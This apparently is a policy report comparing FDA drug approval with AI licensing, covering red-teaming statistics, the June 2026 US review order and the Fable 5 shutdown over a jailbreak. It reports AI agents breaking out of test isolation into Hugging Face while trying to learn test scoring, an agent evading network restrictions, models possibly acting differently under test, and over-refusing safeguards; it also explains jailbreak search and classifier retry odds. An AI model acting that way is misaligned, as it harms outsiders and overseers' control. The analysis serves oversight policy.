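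A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it did, running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. *Certified Safe* compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut emissions only in laboratory tests. Regulators noticed discrepancies, but the company kept explaining them away until an employee admitted the truth in 2015.

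### Why zero failures prove less for AI

Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, but only for requests drawn at random from the same source as the test requests. Attackers search for a request that works rather than picking requests at random.

Someone searching for a jailbreak may get clues from the model's responses, since a partial answer or a hedged refusal suggests which wording to pursue. Such clues can make a search much shorter. For example, a lock with nine dials of ten digits has a billion combinations, and only one opens it. A burglar who tries 3,000 at random has a 3 in a million chance of success, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, the burglar needs at most 90 tries.

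A successful attack can also spread. A jailbreak that one person discovers may work for everyone who hears about it, so failures can stay at zero for months and then rise into the thousands. Harm from a drug is more predictable because one patient's bad reaction does not cause another's. If a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, it will harm about 1,000 in a million, usually give or take only about 30 (√1,000 ≈ 32).

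It would be more informative to count attackers than requests. If 30 expert teams try independently to defeat the safeguards and all fail, the rule of three still allows for a success rate of up to 10% among similar teams. If 50 such teams attack after release, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the regulator would need to see about 300 teams fail, and even then there could be about a 40% chance that at least one of the next 50 would succeed. These figures also assume that later attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers.

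Red-teaming is therefore most useful when it finds a weakness. When it doesn't, a regulator might learn more from how quickly the developer can detect and block a new jailbreak, because jailbreaks take time to spread. A quick response only helps if the model runs on the developer's servers, since a developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

### Seeing the tests and the training

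Drug trials are hard to hide because a company needs the FDA's permission to start one, and hospitals, outside scientists and statisticians take part. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model thousands of times on its own computers and choose which results to report. Carpenter and Ezell found that developers' disclosures were inconsistent and incomplete. They contrasted this with banking, where government agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022.

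Companies may not complete the tests they promise, even when the regulator knows about them. Of the 85 postmarket commitments that Carpenter and Ezell cite for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 after five years and submitted another 8 for review. They had less reason to hurry once their drugs were approved. The problem would be worse for an AI regulator that approved models on a promise of later testing. According to *Certified Safe*, developers release a new generation every year or two, so most of the results could arrive after the model was obsolete.

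In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to have independent evaluators work inside their companies, according to the news agency ANI. But these pledges are voluntary, and the companies could withdraw them.

Carpenter and Ezell were more hopeful about detecting the development of new models. Unapproved drugs are hard to sell widely, partly because insurers will not pay for them. For AI, the best clue is computing power. A large training run needs many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which cloud companies or inspectors can notice. For this reason, *Certified Safe* considers secret training a fairly minor problem. By September 2026 Epoch AI, an outside organisation, was able to publish a ranking of the largest AI data centres by power capacity.

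It is much harder to see what a company does with a model after training it. A developer could finish a supervised training run and have its own engineers using the model the same day. *Certified Safe* lists this among the problems that need much more research and proposes whistleblower protection as one defence. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. OpenAI broke no rule by using the model, but outsiders saw the results only because the company chose to publish them.

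### Enforcing the rules

The FDA can punish companies that sell unapproved drugs. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA can also ban offenders from the industry and ask border officials to stop suspect products. A similar AI agency could fine a company that sells access to a model from servers in the United States, or order it to stop. The agency would have much less power over a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free. Many of the strongest open-weight models in September 2026, including Xiaomi's, came from Chinese companies, and people can download them without anything passing through customs.

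Carpenter and Ezell find some encouragement in drug regulation. European countries once had weaker standards than the United States, and a race to the bottom seemed possible, but Europe moved towards the American approach. Many observers now think European rules are stricter than American ones. A large market can give foreign companies a reason to meet its standards, but that reason is weaker for a developer that gives its model away, because it has fewer sales to lose.

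### When the test itself causes harm

All this assumes that the main danger comes after release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between July 11 and 13 some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

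Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company discovered only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

Other incidents were similar. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an OpenAI agent evaded network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

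A rule that applied only to release would not have covered any of this activity. Drug law requires a review at the equivalent point, when the FDA has 30 days to assess a drug before the sponsor first gives it to people. Also, unlike the volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

A similar permission for AI could cover tests that might harm outsiders. A developer might begin with a few agents on a closed network, much as Phase 1 begins with a few volunteers, and use a thousand only after showing that the network contains them. Inspectors would have to look for ways out of the network themselves rather than rely on a written application, because a developer can wrongly believe that its agents are isolated, as OpenAI did.

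Developers run many tests, and a 30-day wait before each one would discourage them from looking for dangerous abilities. It would make more sense to approve a testing facility once and let the developer run a range of experiments there. *Certified Safe* proposes something like this for data centres, which could get advance permission to train models up to a certain level of security.

Carpenter and Ezell had already suggested a different reason to require approval earlier. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, but an unreleased model could be stolen and used. They raised the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, certain later changes to a model, or the operation of large data centres.

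### Delay, capture and competition

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson set out many of the objections to licensing in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. They argue that AI is used in every industry, so a regulator responsible for all of it would need to know about everything from policing to music. They would rather have existing agencies deal with particular uses. Their argument is strong against approving every application, but weaker against an agency that examines only the largest models for a few catastrophic dangers, because such an agency would need much narrower expertise.

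Their complaint about delay is harder to answer. Companies update AI products weekly or even daily, so an official audit could be obsolete before it is finished. *Certified Safe* proposes limiting the delay by having the regulator agree on tests while the model is still training. Companies could also fix safety problems after release without taking the model off the market, as long as they told the regulator.

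Some delay would remain, because the regulator would demand more evidence than developers would collect on their own. *Certified Safe* says that no company's lead lasts more than a year. If so, a three-month review would use up at least a quarter of that lead, unless rivals faced the same wait. Users would also lose benefits during the delay, and few would know what they had missed, as with the blood-pressure drugs of the 1960s.

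Thierer and Chilson also warn of capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. They think an agency devoted to one industry is especially vulnerable, because it and the established companies both dislike disruption. The AI Now Institute, which wants stricter regulation, has the same worry. Fees from drug and device companies covered $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it has used the money.

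Congress could fund an AI regulator from taxes instead, but the agency would still need staff who understood the technology. *Certified Safe* cites a survey in which only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. Many recruits would therefore have to come from the companies they would regulate, and some would hope to return. A ban on returning would reduce the conflict of interest but make hiring harder.

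Licensing could also protect large companies from competition. Guha and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that it may concentrate development in large organisations. This can happen without corruption, because frequent applicants learn what reviewers want and tend to get faster decisions. Altman's support for licensing did not ease this concern.

*Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem, because its threshold would exempt small companies and the government could subsidise new entrants. But that depends on the threshold staying high. As training becomes more efficient, smaller companies will be able to build equally dangerous models, and the regulator will have to cover those companies too or leave their models unreviewed. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may work better when an industry has only a few large firms. If so, the concentration that critics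 fear would make the regulator's job easier.

The last economic objection is that developers would move abroad. Requiring approval before sale would weaken the incentive to leave, because a company could not avoid the requirement by relocating. Requiring approval before training, which *Certified Safe* also proposes, would give companies more reason to leave unless other countries adopted similar rules. However, the security checks before training could protect American companies from theft, which might otherwise let foreign competitors catch up at little cost.

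Any American regulator would also have to withstand legal challenges. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The AI Now Institute concludes that Congress would have to give a new AI agency its powers explicitly, including the power to settle questions that the law leaves open. It also expects free-speech challenges, since rules about a model's output can resemble rules about what a publisher may print. It suggests that requiring approval for the sale of a product might be legally safer than requiring it for marketing, which triggers the FDA's review of a drug.

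## The US order of June 2026: voluntary review before release

No American agency has the power to approve frontier models before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets developers volunteer their models for government review and rules out requiring permission to release them. By the end of that month, his administration had used a separate law to take one company's model offline and asked another company to limit a launch. Critics on the left and the right now call this licensing.

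### A drug standard, then a voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave a few partners access so they could strengthen their defences. The Trump administration had promised to leave AI developers alone, but now began to consider reviewing models before release. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, that standard would have kept a model off the market whenever the evidence of its safety was inconclusive.

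The order that officials drafted that month was much less demanding. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which developers could share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release. The draft had no penalties and expressly ruled out licensing. Even so, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, and other technology leaders reportedly phoned the president to object just before the signing planned for May 21. Trump postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

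According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Sacks and other advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. This is the drug-lag complaint applied to AI. The objection was weaker against this draft than it would be against a real FDA for AI, because the draft gave nobody the power to hold a model back.

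*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the draft with the order Trump signed on June 2. The main change it identifies is a cut in the government's period of access from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

The length of the review matters if officials use the time to attack a model's safeguards. Suppose they make ten independent attempts a week and all fail. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 15% after 14 days, about 7% after 30 days and about 2% after 90 days.

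### How a model becomes "covered"

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process.

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified benchmarks for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. They also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
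2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the Department of War.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

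The order does not name the people who will run the tests. The Commerce Department already had a centre for testing frontier models, but the order does not mention it. Commerce helps design the process, but the NSA does not have to consult it about a particular model.

Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were poor at hacking. The benchmark measures what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. In the rule p < B/(B + H), a high score is mostly evidence about H, the harm a model could do. An official would still have to estimate p, the probability of that harm, and B, the value of the model's benefits.

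If the test questions are secret, developers cannot train their models on them and attackers learn less about what to try, but mistakes in the tests are also harder to find. OpenAI could find the faulty scoring in SWE-bench Verified only because it had the problems and the scoring code. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which may or may not be enough to reveal such a fault.

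De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the threshold. American export rules have long worked this way. They state the encryption key length or processor speed at which controls apply, so a company can work out its obligations without knowing how the government assesses the technology. A threshold for hacking ability would be harder to specify than a key length because it depends on the tasks in the test.

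Despite its limits, the benchmark could be useful to a stricter regime. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the order ruled out an FDA for AI while building a government test that can detect when a model becomes dangerous, which such an agency would need.

### What the 30 days come before

News reports disagreed about when the government would get access. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that it would be up to 30 days before a developer releases a model "more broadly", while Mitchell put it before release. The order sets it at up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so the government gets access first, then selected partners, and later the public. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer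 could offer a single day and still meet the order's terms.

The order sets no length for the partners' stage, which may matter more for safety than the government's. A bank or hospital can use a strong model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers get the same model. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each week, they will have fixed 19% after two weeks and about 75% after 13. Delaying a hacking model can therefore reduce the harm it would do, unlike delaying a drug, which produces evidence but leaves the drug just as harmful.

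This only works if the partners include the organisations that attackers would target. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often have few staff to act on a long list of flaws.

### If officials find a serious risk

The order does not specify what happens if officials decide that a model is dangerous, and it does not require the developer to fix a problem or delay the launch. It also does not state what the 30 days are for, as the legal website Just Security points out, although press reports suggested that officials would use the time to find and deal with vulnerabilities.

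An objection under the June order has no legal effect. The FDA, by contrast, can use its own 30-day review to stop a drug trial, and even under the 1938 law a timely objection kept a drug off the market.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but officials can still use their existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model.

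The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered and provides no way to appeal the decision. It also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no guidance on whether developers should resubmit modified models. Like most executive orders, it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The 60 days ended on August 1. In late July, it was still uncertain how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

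According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. One person quoted in the article calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism", and another says it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on Axios's sources, goes further and claims that open models are exempt from review. This would be a large gap, since a dangerous open model can be stopped only before release. But a promise not to restrict models after release does not rule out reviewing them beforehand, and outsiders cannot check which account is right.

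The same piece claims that the reviewed models stay in secure environments and that the framework limits their use by developers' own staff during the 30 days. If so, the review would affect how companies use the models internally, which the order does not mention. Most proposals for regulating models at release would not restrict internal use.

Secrecy about the rules, as distinct from the tests, makes it hard for a developer to show that officials have treated it differently from a rival. Developers can ask officials how the framework applies to them, but they have no published text to cite. A drug sponsor that disagrees with the FDA can point to the law, the agency's guidance and its past decisions.

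### The request about GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models widely on June 26. At the government's request, it gave them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, the company's head, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with the government to release the models generally as fast as it could. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release them broadly. The government's framework did not yet exist, so officials had made the request without an agreed procedure.

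A week later CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun to decide which organisations would get early access to new models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners. If the report was right, officials had gone beyond the order, under which developers and the government choose partners together.

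| | The order as written | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | Nothing; the government measures cyber ability | Unknown; officials published no standard |
| Who must show it? | Nobody; developers may offer access | OpenAI described its plans and the models' capabilities |
| Who judges? | The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, but nobody rules on its release | Administration officials |
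| What happens during the dispute? | The developer may release the model | Only selected partners had access |
| How can anyone reverse the decision? | The order provides no procedure | Officials agreed to a broad launch after about two weeks |

### Is it licensing?

Some critics had expected this. On the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as setting up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

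In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the review is not voluntary in practice. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused the government's request, because the government had punished Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI then waited for the government's agreement before launching widely. Conner concludes that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when companies have seen the consequences of refusing.

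Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries mainly about favouritism. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company's model when the president's family had invested in a rival. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but only with public disclosure and a right to challenge them in court.

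Conner (2026) returned to the subject on October 13 with *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare. The government had still not released the framework, and he asked which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The administration rejects this description. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. This is legally correct, since OpenAI could have refused the request and the order has no penalties. A company might also agree for its own reasons. For example, if an attacker later misused the model, OpenAI could point out that it had followed the government's advice.

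The critics still have the better argument about GPT-5.6. Its developer postponed a planned launch and expanded access only after officials agreed, as a company would if it needed permission. It is less clear from one case whether later developers will do the same.

But even if the system is licensing, it may not be approval regulation. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the regulator must base its decision on the results of required tests. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows whether any test result led officials to ask for the limited launch or to end it. The FDA can be slow and overcautious, but it tells a rejected sponsor what evidence was missing.

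### The testing centre

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to test frontier models. Under Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies let it test their models before release, and it published some of its findings.

A week after Trump signed the June order, Hindustan Times reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. The White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role. A White House spokeswoman responded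 that the whole administration was working closely together.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, then became acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, notes that Fall's departure left federal oversight of AI without a permanent head less than two weeks before the framework was due.

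In September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changed no statute and imposed nothing on companies. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In November, news spread that CAISSI's staff were reporting to the White House. The original source, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, cited two unnamed former officials, who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the president or the industry, while others think that it could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions, but said that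 Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

### Ten million dollars and no published reviews

According to AP, the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At $250,000 a person for pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The FDA employs thousands of people. Its 2024 budget for medical product safety was $4.6 billion, 460 times the centre's, and more than half of it came from company fees. Developers pay no fees under the June order, so the centre depends on Congress for its funding and does not have to negotiate its budget with the companies it tests.

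The comparison exaggerates the difference because the FDA oversees many thousands of products, while CAISI needs to examine only a few models at a time. But it also understates the difference, because sponsors pay for drug trials and the FDA mostly checks the results, whereas the government's AI testers have to do much of the experimental work themselves.

That work is getting harder as companies release agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor told AP there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A tester has to examine every step, because checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

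The FDA also publishes many of its reviewers' reports. Outsiders learned from them that the agency's own statistician had opposed approving aducanumab, and could judge his reasons against the neurologists'. If a CAISSI scientist disagreed with the NSA about a model today, the public would probably not find out.

### Changes up to December

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, will also run the White House cyber office while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for National Cyber Director, awaits Senate confirmation, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. The order requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director before deciding whether a model is covered. With Clayton in that role, the consultation will provide less of an outside view, because he already oversees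 the NSA.

The administration has meanwhile asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. On December 3, officials met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By January 31, 2027, the companies have committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. A company that fails its audit could still release its model, unless officials again used export controls or another law to stop it.

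## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn and restored over a disputed risk

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep American technology away from foreign rivals, to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. Officials believed that users could get past the model's safeguards, a weakness Anthropic called minor. The model returned on July 1, after Anthropic had changed the safeguards and government testers had examined them.

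### Released on Tuesday, offline by Friday night

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for use in defending software against attack. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking attempts.

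According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and suspected that no developer could yet prevent them all.

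It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that officials knew about the release and did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another told Reuters the company had received approval.

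Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

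Anthropic and the government describe Friday, June 12, differently. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Officials say they had already spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

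Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter would have this effect, he phoned Lutnick, who said that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

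### Eighteen days of talks

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. The same day, cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government in a letter to lift the controls, complaining that it had taken the best models away from people who defend software. Reuters reported more than 80 signatures, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than 100. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

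On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100 of these partners, all US-based companies or federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than Fable 5's safeguards. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations.

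### What the sides disagreed about

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the flaws. The company described the exploit code on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask.

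David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, described the jailbreak as much more serious. He wrote that it allowed "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Most of the dispute was over a factual question: how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already get elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats, because they fell short of Mythos. If officials had accepted Anthropic's account, that the jailbreak gave users nothing those models couldn't, they would have had no reason to single out Fable 5. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, so if it had agreed with officials that the jailbreak gave everyone those abilities, it could hardly have defended leaving the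 jailbreak in place.

The Amazon report could not settle this alone. A strong model and a weak one will both find an easy flaw, so matching results on easy flaws do not show that the technique would fail on hard ones. A better test would try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but officials did not publish the results. Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

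The two sides also disagreed about what should happen to the model while the risk was being assessed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no shutdown if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic objected that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one would stop nearly all launches. The dispute was over the burden of proof. Rosiglitazone stayed on sale for years while experts argued over whether it caused heart attacks, whereas Fable 5 went offline until Anthropic could satisfy officials.

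Some officials may have had reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had been giving more organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a similar worry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Fixing the jailbreak would have done little to address these concerns.

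The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic for months. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Without published evidence, outsiders could not rule out that the order was a punishment, though this history does not prove that it was.

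### What ended the dispute

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. According to the company, it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and anything that gets through is too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that had reproduced Amazon's results. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the classifier made almost no difference to what an attacker could get. It mattered only if the technique could have been used to get more than Amazon did, as officials feared.

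A US official told Axios that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, so the company made more. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since testers can rate safeguards highly and still want one flaw fixed. But if CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards too, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker. CAISI could no longer publish its assessments, so outsiders have only these second-hand accounts.

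Lutnick wrote in his letter of June 30 that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). He listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The company separately promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to supply computing power for government testing.

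The letter also lets the department reconsider the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so.

Lutnick wrote on social media that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Four weeks earlier, the president had disclaimed any licensing of models in his order on voluntary review.

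| | June 12 to 30 | After June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | That the models are safe enough, by a standard officials did not publish | That circumstances have changed or Anthropic has broken a commitment |
| Who must show it? | Anthropic | The Commerce Department, but only to its own satisfaction |
| Who judges? | The commerce secretary, after CAISI, the NSA and other agencies give their views | The commerce secretary |
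| What happens during the dispute? | Fable 5 stays offline | Fable 5 stays on sale until the department acts |
| How can anyone reverse the decision? | The department can lift the controls | The department can reimpose the controls |

### What a 99% block rate means

The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known weakness, but it doesn't measure protection against techniques that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it tested or how much their wording varied.

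A 1% failure rate is less reassuring against someone who can retry. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

In practice the attempts may not be independent. A classifier might always block one wording, however often an attacker repeats it, but always miss another. An attacker who found the second wording could keep using it.

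The developer can also watch for people who keep trying. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. If it closed an account after five blocked requests, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of success with each account and would need 14 accounts for an even chance. That might deter a casual attacker, but it would hardly stop a foreign intelligence service, the kind of user that worried Lutnick.

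Most attackers would need more than one forbidden answer. If an attack requires ten, and each takes 100 attempts on average, the attacker must make about 1,000 attempts, which gives the company more chances to notice.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how little skill and retrying it needs, and how easily other people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, because it was simple and news outlets around the world reported on it after June 12.

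Stricter blocking also affects legitimate users. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of malicious requests but also blocks 1% of legitimate ones will block about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Anthropic admits that its new classifier interferes more often with routine coding. Overcautious safeguards can even hinder the victims of an attack. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones were too ready to refuse, according to a letter from five U.S. senators (2026).

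### How the FDA withdraws a drug

American drug law has a procedure for withdrawing an approved drug when the company objects.

| | FDA withdrawal | Controls on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A provision written for withdrawing drugs | Export law, which the department had never used on access to an AI model |
| Published standard | Evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or substantial evidence that it works is lacking | None for AI models |
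| Notice | The FDA tells the company its grounds in advance | A phone call and a 90-minute deadline, by Anthropic's account |
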